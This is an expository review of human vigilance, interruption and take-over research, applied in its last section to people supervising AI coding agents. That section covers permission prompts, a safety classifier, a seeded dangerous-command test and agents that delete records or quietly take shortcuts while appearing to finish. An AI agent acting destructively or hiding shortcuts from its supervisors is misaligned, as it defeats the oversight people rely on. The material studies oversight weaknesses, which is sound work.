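Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants in their artificial baggage-screening task missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards and medical images.

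When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they give up the search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Participants had a much stricter criterion when targets were rare (an effect size of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not differ significantly.

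A stricter criterion can be a sensible response when targets are rare. If half the images contain a target, a searcher with a d′ of 2 who wants to minimise total errors should use a criterion that misses 16 per cent of targets. If one image in 100 contains a target, the best criterion is so strict that the searcher misses about 90 per cent of them. The miss rate returns to 16 per cent only if a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. An employer who rewards staff for their overall share of correct decisions therefore encourages them to overlook rare dangers.

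Caruso and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the size of the effect outside the laboratory. Laboratory figures may be too high, because the effect was larger in experiments that told participants after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, which may reflect selective publication. However, the figures may also be too low, because the effect grew with the difference in frequency between common and rare targets. Most experiments set rare targets at 2 to 5 per cent, whereas fewer than 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer.

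Experience does not clearly protect against this effect. Radiologists and airport security officers show it too, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

High miss rates in real screening do not by themselves show that rarity causes people to miss targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, but the targets may simply have been hard to see. Researchers cannot check this by making cancers common in a real clinic. In the English mammography data, 19 per cent of the cancers found within three years had not been detected at screening, and some may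 not have been visible at the time.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays before an answer. Only inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback helped. Searchers kept a looser criterion for a while after these bursts, but they also gave more false alarms. Other researchers got participants to detect more targets by falsely telling them they had missed some, but an employer who did this would be deceiving the staff. In breast screening, inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

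### Automation that almost never fails

Supervisors of automation watch for its failures, which are rare. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several flight-related tasks at once while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition of complacency, which is that an operator checks the automation less often than they should and performance suffers as a result. It occurs in experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

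The weak point of the definition of complacency is the phrase "less often than they should". If a system fails once in a year, an operator with other duties would be foolish to check it every ten seconds, and may miss the failure even on a sensible schedule. Nobody can call that complacency without first stating how often a good operator would have checked. An employer who blames the operator's attitude may also overlook a badly designed job.

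Field evidence is more complicated. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers who used automation in their normal work. Those who intervened often differed from those who seldom did in how well they understood the automation, but not in how reliable they thought it was. Signallers who understood it better were more willing to leave it unmonitored. The observations do not show whether this was justified confidence or a risk. The psychological cause is also uncertain. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether higher reliability makes the mind wander more and found no link, but with only 16 participants it could easily have missed one.

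Better automation can make the remaining failures harder to catch. Operators have less reason to look, and they learn to expect that nothing is wrong. They also see fewer failures, so they have less chance to learn what one looks like. Engineers tend to fix the common and obvious faults first, so the remaining ones are likely to be unusual.

Better automation can still be safer overall, even if operators miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month and its operator misses 20 per cent, so 20 go uncorrected. If engineers reduce the errors to 10 and the operator's miss rate rises to 60 per cent, only 6 go uncorrected. The miss rate can rise at most fivefold, from 20 to 100 per cent, so cutting the system's errors by more than fivefold must reduce the number that go uncorrected.

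Anyone who assumes that the operator will still catch 80 per cent of errors would wrongly predict 2 uncorrected errors instead of 6. If the employer relied on that prediction to give the operator four times as many systems, there would be at least 24 uncorrected errors, more than before the improvement.

### Predicting a direction without a size

For a new control room, the experiments support these expectations:

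| Change in the work | Likely effect | What the size depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Longer continuous watch | More missed or late detections | Breaks, pace of routine events, how long signals stay visible |
| More, faster or closer objects to follow by eye | Fewer followed correctly | Labels, screen layout, practice |
| Two decisions closer together | Later response to the second | Length of the first decision |
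| Rarer faults | Larger share missed | Feedback, penalties for misses and false alarms |
| More reliable automation | Larger share of its failures missed | Other duties, understanding of the system |

Published effect sizes can't fill in the missing numbers because they describe shifts in statistical units, and the effect of a shift on misses depends on how easy the signals are to see. If a watcher with a d′ of 2 becomes stricter by half a unit, misses rise from 16 to 31 per cent. For a watcher with a d′ of 4, the same shift raises misses from 2 to 7 per cent. A designer would need to know d′ and the starting criterion for the actual displays and staff, and anyone who has measured those could also measure the misses.

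A designer also can't add up the effects from separate experiments. Someone who monitors a very reliable system late in a shift faces rare faults, a trusted machine and a long watch at the same time. Each can make the person demand more evidence before intervening, so their effects may overlap. They may also reinforce each other, for instance if trusting the machine makes the person's mind more likely to wander. Experiments that vary one condition at a time can't show which happens.

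## The cost of returning to a task

A supervisor who notices a problem in time may still not be ready to deal with it. If their attention was elsewhere, they first have to rebuild their situation awareness. The time this takes and the errors they make while doing it are called the reacquisition cost.

Returning to a task takes extra work because the person has to recall what they were doing and update their picture of a situation that has changed. Suppose an operator is halfway through planning a detour for a delivery robot when another robot sends an urgent request that takes 40 seconds to answer. The operator then has to remember which streets they had already ruled out, and find out where the first robot is now and whether the van that blocked its way has left.

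Some tasks involve mainly one of these processes. A writer who answers the phone comes back to the same half-finished sentence and only has to remember how it was going to end. A driver who looks up from a film has to take in a scene they haven't watched for several minutes, but has no half-finished plan to recall. A person who supervises several autonomous systems has to do both regularly.

### How a goal fades from memory

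Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain recall with a model in which goals follow the same rules as other memories. A goal here is a mental record of something the person intends to do. Each goal has an activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. The activation m is

m = ln(n / √T),

where n is how many times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it.

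The model assumes that someone concentrating on a goal retrieves it once every 100 milliseconds, so two seconds of concentration give an n of 20 and an activation of ln(20/√2), or 2.65. If the person then turns to something else, n stays at 20 while T keeps growing. Activation falls to 1.26 after 30 seconds away and to 0.93 after 60, so most of that minute's loss comes in the first 30 seconds.

The interrupting task also introduces new goals. Just after a person has concentrated on a new goal for two seconds, its activation is 2.65, well above the old goal's. Altmann and Trafton argue that the old goal can then return only through a cue, something in the surroundings or the person's own thoughts that raises the old goal's activation.

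For a cue to be useful, the person must have attended to it together with the goal before the interruption, because that is when the link between them forms. The cue must also bring few other goals to mind. For the operator in the example, a half-drawn detour that stays on the map would meet both conditions. A flashing border around any robot with an unfinished task would meet neither, since the operator didn't see it while planning the detour and has seen it around many other robots.

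Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and must postpone some moves until others are done. Applying the model to a control room is an extrapolation, but other researchers have tested its main prediction, that people take longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption.

### Resuming after an interruption

In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the computer hid the recorder and showed another task, such as following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. Resumption time was the time between the recorder's reappearance and the student's next click.

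In the first experiment, the interruptions lasted 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Students took an average of 1.55 seconds to resume, 0.6 seconds longer than the 0.95 seconds between clicks in sessions without interruptions. The delay was just over a second when compared with the rest of the interrupted sessions, in which students clicked every 0.51 seconds.

A second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The average resumption time, in milliseconds, closely followed the curve

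1,032 + 189.4 ln(d),

where d is the length of the interruption in seconds. This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. The increase began to level off at some point between 13 and 23 seconds. Errors also became more common. After 3 seconds, 2 per cent of first clicks departed from the student's usual sequence, compared with 10 per cent after 38 or 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues left these clicks out of the timings, so resumption time alone understates the cost.

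The levelling off may explain why Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found that interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes did no harm. The study also measured performance on the whole task, where a delay of half a second could easily go unnoticed.

The third experiment varied what the students did during interruptions of 3 to 13 seconds:

| During the interruption | Mean resumption time | Wrong first clicks | Added per extra second away |
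|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 2% | 11 ms |
| Following the aeroplane symbol | 1.61 s | 1% | 13 ms |
| Comparing each spoken letter with the last | 1.79 s | 6% | 39 ms |

People can easily keep the goal in mind during a blank screen, but can hardly do so during the letter task. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found, with a different puzzle, that longer and more complex interruptions slowed people down. It is less clear that time itself causes the forgetting. Monk and colleagues think fading plays a part, but acknowledge that a build-up of competing goals could produce the same pattern. If competition is the main cause, ten short requests in a minute could do more harm in a control room than a single long one.

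All these times come from favourable conditions. The recorder didn't change while the student was away, the computer put the cursor back where it had been, and the selected button was still marked. Applying the 1.5-second figure to a control room would mean using a time for recall alone, with good cues and after less than a minute away. Extending the curve to half an hour gives only 2.5 seconds, but Monk and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions beyond one minute.

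Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that interruptions continued to affect performance after people had resumed the task, so the disruption doesn't end with the first click.

### Losing track of automated work

An operator can lose track of a system without being interrupted, by leaving the work to it. Researchers call this being out of the loop. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When it failed, they had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

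People's loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who receives a finished decision has less reason to work through the information behind it. If they are right, watching the screen is not enough to keep a supervisor aware, because a person can watch a robot choose its route for an hour without considering why it avoids certain streets.

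One possible remedy is to leave part of each decision to the operator, such as choosing between routes that the software proposes. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined such intermediate levels of automation in a task where the situation kept changing. However, research on how the degree of automation affects people has had mixed results. Involving the operator in every decision also takes time, which reduces the number of systems one person can supervise.

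### How long drivers need to see the road

Driving researchers have measured how quickly people build a picture of a scene from nothing. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. The videos lasted 1 to 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each video, the viewers placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed.

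Different parts of the picture took different amounts of time:

- Viewers made fewer errors about lanes after 3 seconds than after 1, but longer videos brought no further improvement.
- For the number of cars, 20 seconds gave no significant advantage over 7.
- For the cars' positions, 20 seconds gave no significant advantage over 12.
- Judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

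Viewers take longer to judge speed because they have to find a car and then watch how its position changes. This was especially hard in the videos because the other cars' speeds were within 2.5 metres per second of the viewer's. A car that is 1.25 metres per second slower gets only 3.75 metres closer in 3 seconds, but 25 metres closer in 20. A driver approaching a stationary lorry at 28 metres per second gets 84 metres closer in 3 seconds and should notice much sooner. The 20-second figure for small differences in speed therefore does not apply to every hazard.

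Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time needed on the road. The traffic was simple, and the viewers were at an engineering university, knew they would have to reproduce the scene, and had no other task to leave. The results may also overestimate the time, because drivers can often ignore cars behind them and the viewers may have forgotten some positions while entering them.

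Viewers who felt they had had enough time did not place the cars significantly more accurately than those who felt rushed. A system that hands over control when the person presses "ready" would rely on this feeling, which was a poor guide to accuracy.

Simulator experiments with actual handovers give similar times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) had drivers resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared, such as a place where a pedestrian might step out. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. The experiment tested no times between 6 and 8 seconds, so the minimum could lie anywhere in that range. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) also write that visually distracted drivers need about 7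 seconds to regain situation awareness.

### When steering and gaze settle

Some researchers measure how long a driver's behaviour keeps changing after the take-over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compared simulator drivers' steering, gaze and bodily signs of stress in time windows that began every 2 seconds, from 0 to 12 seconds after the take-over.

The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road did not change significantly after the 2-second window. Steering variability, measured as the standard deviation of the steering wheel angle, changed significantly until the 8-second window. Of its total change over the period, 44 per cent had occurred by the 2-second window, 69 per cent by the 4-second and about 92 per cent by the 8-second. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds.

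The experiments reviewed in the same paper gave drivers an average of 6 seconds between the request and the hazard. A driver who takes over after 3 seconds reaches the hazard 3 seconds later, when steering is probably little more than halfway to settling.

Lu and colleagues cite earlier simulator research by Merat and colleagues (2014) and by Desmond and colleagues (1998), which suggests that drivers may need much longer, up to 20 or 40 seconds, to stabilise the vehicle fully. The estimates range from 8 to 40 seconds partly because researchers define stability differently. A test that looks for significant changes between neighbouring time windows can miss a slow improvement, especially with few participants.

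A driver whose steering has settled may still not understand the situation. Someone can hold a steady course on a straight road without knowing that a car is coming up in the next lane. Unsettled steering may come from swerving around an obstacle, which can be the right response.

### From the first input to understanding

Suppose a driver who is playing a game receives a take-over request at 100 km/h and first turns the wheel after 3 seconds. This is close to the 2.72-second average of published take-over times. The timeline below compares this moment with results from several experiments. According to Lu and colleagues, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers looked away from the other task after an average of 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. The viewing times from the video experiment start when the driver looks up, so the timeline adds half a second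 to each.

| Time after the request | What the driver has done or can do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Looks up from the game | 14 m |
| 1.5 s | Has hands on the wheel | 42 m |
| 3 s | Turns the wheel for the first time, which ends the take-over time | 83 m |
| 3.5 s | Knows which lanes the other cars are in | 97 m |
| 7.5 s | Knows how many cars there are | 208 m |
| 8 s | Detects a latent hazard as well as someone who has been driving all along | 222 m |
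| 12.5 s | Knows roughly where the cars are | 347 m |
| Over 20 s | Still improving at judging small differences in speed | Over 550 m |

Drivers turn the wheel 5 seconds (139 metres) before they can detect latent hazards normally, and 9.5 seconds before they know where the other cars are. A designer who allowed 3 seconds because drivers respond in that time would give control to someone who has barely started to look around. The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 are long enough for drivers to detect latent hazards normally again, but shorter than the times in the last two rows of the table.

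The timeline combines averages from different people and tasks, so no driver would follow it exactly. Drivers can also take some actions without a complete picture. To brake for a stationary lorry, they need to know little more than that it is in their lane, but to change lanes they need to know whether a car is approaching from behind and how fast. The time budget should therefore cover the hardest decision the person may have to make, measured up to the first correct action. If the car can always brake safely by itself and the driver only has to choose a route, the standard can be much looser.

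### Making the return shorter

Earlier notice helps drivers prepare. In one simulator experiment, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29 per cent of latent hazards when they had 4 seconds' notice and 47 per cent when they had 6, so they still missed more than half with the longer notice.

In another experiment, people who had eight seconds to prepare for an interruption later resumed the first task faster than people who had to switch immediately, although the latter group improved with practice. In a control room, delaying a robot's request for eight seconds makes no sense if it only saves the operator the half second or so that recall added in the video recorder task. It could make sense if the robot can safely wait and the pause prevents an error, such as sending a half-finished route.

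Good cues avoid the delay in resuming a task. Software can keep a half-drawn route on the screen, return the operator to the same view and mark the last completed step. Experiments have supported Altmann and Trafton's prediction that cues in the surroundings help people retrieve a goal. But cues restore only the old plan, and an operator who resumes it quickly may send a robot down a street that has since closed.

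A summary of changes helps the operator with the updating instead. It could list what has happened since the operator last looked, for instance that the robot has moved 40 metres, the van has left and a cyclist is approaching. The video experiment suggests that showing small differences in speed would save the most time, because people need many seconds to judge them by eye, whereas software that tracks the cars can display them at once. But a summary can only contain what the system has detected. If the robot needs help because it has failed to recognise an obstacle, the summary will omit the most important fact, and an operator who relies on it may look at the camera picture less carefully.

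Tests of such an aid should measure the quality of decisions as well as their speed. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites Gold and colleagues' conclusion that some interfaces made drivers react faster but act less well. Those interfaces would have counted as improvements if judged by take-over time alone.

### Why the length of the cost varies

The finding that people perform worse just after returning to a task carries over well between domains. It holds for puzzles, video recorder programming, navigation and driving, and the effect is generally larger when people have been away longer or have had a harder task in the meantime. A designer can safely assume that a supervisor who switches between systems will be slower and make more mistakes just after each switch than one who has followed the same system throughout.

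Recovery time carries over poorly between domains. Measured times range from about half a second for the next click on an unchanged screen to more than 20 seconds for judging the speeds of surrounding cars. They differ mainly because the situations changed at different rates, but also because the experiments provided different cues and defined recovery differently. The supervisor of a warehouse robot that has stood still for ten minutes may have less to catch up on than a driver who stopped watching the car five seconds ago. The recall curve doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on how long the person has been away.

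The time an operator needs to return to a task is worth including in the calculations even when it is uncertain. If the interaction time in the earlier fan-out example left it out, adding 10 seconds per visit would lower fan-out from 4 to 3, and adding 20 would lower it to 2.5. The employer therefore has to measure this delay with its own robots and screens to know whether the operator can handle three robots or only two.

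## Supervising software agents

An AI agent is a program that is built on a language model and acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files, clicking through websites or investigating security alerts. Someone who returns to an agent usually has to read, whereas the operator of a delivery robot can look at its camera picture. Few measurements exist of people supervising agents, so supervisors tend to borrow figures from drivers, drone operators and nurses.

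### How the work differs

Agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents and about 5.3 for an adult reader. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word.) It also cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 40 tokens a second, an agent would write those words in under two minutes, but a person would need more than 13 minutes to read them, and longer if they were code.

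The work also comes in bursts. An agent may run a dozen commands in a minute and then wait ten minutes for a test to finish. The harm can be immediate, as when an agent deletes a database, or delayed, as when it writes a billing program that overcharges customers from the following month. A wrong line of code is harder to notice than a stationary lorry on the road, because it looks much like a correct one.

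### Mistakes that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice such mistakes. Thirty-six people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code was correct. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

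Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the average is a poor guide to other code.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is presumably repair time, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have revealed the defects they missed.

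A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers, and the experiment showed no overall benefit from seeing a failure.

Keyboard activity was a misleading sign of supervision. Participants typed nothing for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. A utilisation log based on keystrokes would record the more careful work as idle time. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from misses either.

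### Approving, automating and interrupting

The largest published body of data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

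Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. But many users had stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

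Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections will have reflected taste or a change of mind, so the figure is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they find the dangerous steps in them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

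Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but someone who no longer gets prompts has to interrupt to make a correction they could once have made by rejecting a command. More interruptions therefore don't mean more supervision in total. Most interruptions also don't seem to concern danger. A Claude model classified the reasons for them, and the most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

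### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor working for Anthropic used a seeded event, a hazard staged during otherwise normal work, to test whether people read what they approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

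Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the decline seen in other long periods of monitoring. However, each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

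Anthropic used the test to justify auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) replaces most permission prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Auto mode was introduced as a preview on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August.

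Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers caught 6, or about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers' check to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. An organisation that adds a human check to an automatic one should therefore not multiply their miss rates as if their errors were independent.

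Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and a developer guarding a live database may do better. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, and without that rate readers can't distinguish inattention from a strict criterion for refusing. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the classifier missed 17 per cent of a separate set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

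The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the test results only if those reviewers read more carefully than the testers did, and an employer would have to check whether they do.

### How many agents per person

It is hard to find a sound figure for how many agents one person can safely supervise. Long and colleagues come closest. They interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own company, Microsoft, and 8 of them usually ran three coding sessions at once. But they had invited people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so three was the smallest number that qualified.

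In a second study, 16 developers each worked on two small software projects, one with their usual tools and one with a new dashboard that showed what every agent was doing. At their busiest, they ran an average of 2.31 agents without the dashboard and 3.25 with it. They also completed 63 per cent more tickets (small programming jobs) per minute with the dashboard.

These numbers describe what people chose to do. The experiment did not test whether people missed more mistakes when assigned more agents, and participants did not have to review the code. The projects also limited the choice. Each had six tickets, but two changed the same file and two others had to be done in order, so about four could sensibly run at once. With the dashboard, participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

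The fan-out formula gives little help at the reading speeds above. If an agent writes for 107 seconds and its supervisor needs 805 seconds to read the result, fan-out is 107/805 + 1, or about 1.1. A supervisor running three agents that write continuously can read less than 5 per cent of their output. The span then depends on how much work the supervisor can safely leave unread, which neglect time does not measure.

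### Older findings in new papers

Several papers from 2026 apply human-factors research to agents, though they contain less new evidence about people than their long reference lists suggest.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) consider a submarine technician who handles the combat system and must also review an AI system's explanations of suspected cyberattacks. They propose to estimate the technician's load from data the submarine already records, without body sensors. For example, more than 15 tracked contacts or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour would count as high load. The software would then withhold low-value alerts, show only the riskiest step of an explanation or, if communications allow, pass the case to experts on shore.

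A separate estimate tracks exposure to attack. During a routine communications window, load is low but exposure is high, so more alerts should reach the technician. Fewer should get through while the crew is evading a torpedo without an outside connection, because load is then high and exposure is low.

The architecture is new, but Conklin and colleagues report no measurements of submarine crews. Their figures on ignored and false alarms come from hospitals and security teams on land. They say the load thresholds need calibration, and they present as a hypothesis their central claim that the submarine's data can predict how well people review. A crew could test this hypothesis by comparing how many seeded events technicians miss under "high" and "low" load.

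*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken, including the assumption that a person can supervise the system. In the paper's example, software continually reassigns tasks to military units, so the number of decisions each officer must follow depends on how fast the software produces them. The officer has the least time to intervene when fighting is most intense.

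The review of testing practices is new evidence, but the claims about span and intervention time rest on earlier studies of robots, remote vehicles and automation, including the 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris. Richard and colleagues leave the assessment of supervision to later research because it needs experiments with people. They note that approval rates can rise because a system has improved or because people have stopped checking. Either could explain Claude Code's rates of 93 and 97 per cent. The researchers therefore recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation. They point out that an agent with a lasting memory can change without a software update, so a test of its supervisor can also go out of date.

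*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. People who delegate their work get less practice at it, lose situation awareness and approve requests out of habit. If developers then train models on that feedback, careless approvals may teach the next model the wrong behaviour. The proposed remedies include deliberate pauses, displays that help people regain awareness, job rotation and practice to preserve skills.

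This position paper presents no new data and builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation" and on recent studies of people who use AI for writing, programming and other work. Few studies have tested whether months of supervising agents make a person worse at supervising them. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents resolved neither more nor fewer defects than others, but a single session with 36 people could have missed a moderate effect.

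*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) has new data on agents' errors but not on their supervisors. Yan and colleagues labelled mistakes in the logs of 163 coding sessions and found that earlier mistakes helped to predict later ones. If errors cluster in this way, a supervisor who finds one should check the next steps more closely. They also devised a policy for when a person should take over, but tested it only on simulated data. The policy assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident promptly, so people who miss three in five silent defects could not follow it.

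### Whether users can be the safeguard

When OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", since the agent would request permission before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time. Passi and Singh use this promise as an example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They criticize companies for giving users a stop button and treating them as the safety mechanism, although users often cannot tell when to press it.

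Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. Otherwise, the user's main role is to take the blame for failures that others could have prevented. They want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect and constrain, and the organisations that use them to provide time, training, authority and independent review after incidents.

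Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. These cases show how a failure can go unnoticed, but not how often users miss one. The two experiments described above provide some evidence on that, and both support the report's pessimistic view of leaving everything to the user.

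The main counter-argument is that people can supervise well if fewer and better-chosen decisions reach them. Anthropic argues that a supervisor need not approve every action but must be able to intervene when it matters. Conklin and colleagues would select decisions for the operator based on risk and the operator's current capacity. Developers already concentrate their effort to some extent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight starts when they configure the agent and plan the work, and continues through checks of the results.

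Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a classifier sends a person only the actions it would block. At the error rates Anthropic measured (17 per cent of dangerous actions missed and 0.4 per cent of harmless ones blocked), the person would see about 5 prompts per 1,000 actions. About one in six prompts would be for a dangerous action, so the person would have good reason to read them.

However, nobody would see the 17 per cent that the classifier missed. Selection also works best for recognisably dangerous actions, such as a mass deletion. The silent defects in the programming experiment had passed every automatic check, so a filter that relied on those checks would have sent none of them to a person.

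The two sides disagree more about who is responsible for selection than about selection itself. Passi and Singh also call for friction at well-chosen points, because an agent loses much of its value if someone has to review every action. Their argument is strongest against a company that chooses what users see and then holds users responsible for what it left out.

### Why a driver's take-over time fails for an agent

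Suppose a company has an employee watch an agent that maintains its customer records. The company has no data of its own, so it uses the average take-over time in the driving experiments, 2.72 seconds, as the expected intervention latency. The agent then runs a command that deletes the records in half a second. The employee recognises the mistake as soon as the command appears and presses "stop" 2.72 seconds later, by which time the agent could have run five such commands.

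With a time budget of half a second, practically every intervention by the employee comes too late. A louder alarm, a clearer screen or a smaller supervisory span would shorten the latency but not bring it within the budget, since even the quickest of the 520 driving conditions had a mean latency of 0.69 seconds.

The driving figure is useful in a car that keeps itself safe while the driver responds, as UN Regulation No. 157 requires. An agent offers no such interval unless somebody builds one in, and there are three ways to give a person time to intervene:

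| Arrangement | Time the employee has | If the employee does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and interrupt | 0.5 seconds | The records are gone |
| Approve the command beforehand | As long as the work can wait | The records stay |
| Delay the command by 10 minutes | 10 minutes | The records are gone after 10 minutes |
| Keep a recoverable copy for 24 hours | 24 hours | The loss is permanent the next day |

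An automatic block can also stop the command, but then the employee's speed plays no part.

The delay has to be long enough for the employee to read what the command will run. A script of 200 words takes about 50 seconds to read at normal speed, so a ten-second delay would expire too soon. An earlier plan that mentions the deletion can serve as advance notice, provided the agent follows it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

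Approving a command before it runs removes the time limit but leaves the risk of a wrong decision. In the nuclear regulator's terms, when the employee only watches the agent, the probability of running out of time (P_t) is practically 1, so the intervention fails however good the employee's judgment is. Prior approval reduces P_t to zero, so the failure rate equals the probability of misjudging the command (P_c). If the employee approved dangerous commands at the same rate as the paid testers, P_c would be 86 per cent.

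### When mistakes stay reversible for hours

Suppose another agent only edits program files, the company stores every earlier version, and no change reaches customers for at least six hours. In a similar case, Anthropic's auto mode allows edits inside a project without consulting the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control, which records each change.

If a developer reviews the new changes every two hours and each review takes half an hour, a mistake goes unnoticed for at most two and a half hours. Whether the developer answers a message in 20 seconds or 20 minutes makes no difference to safety. Take-over times are irrelevant here too, this time because they are far too short.

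The number of agents one developer can supervise now depends on reviewing capacity. If a proper check takes 11 minutes and each agent finishes two tasks an hour, two agents need 44 minutes of the developer's hour and three need 66, so the developer can run a third agent only by checking less.

The six hours help only if the developer recognises the mistake. With P_t close to zero, the failure rate is again P_c. If developers missed silent defects as often as the participants in the experiment did, 61 per cent of those defects would still reach customers.

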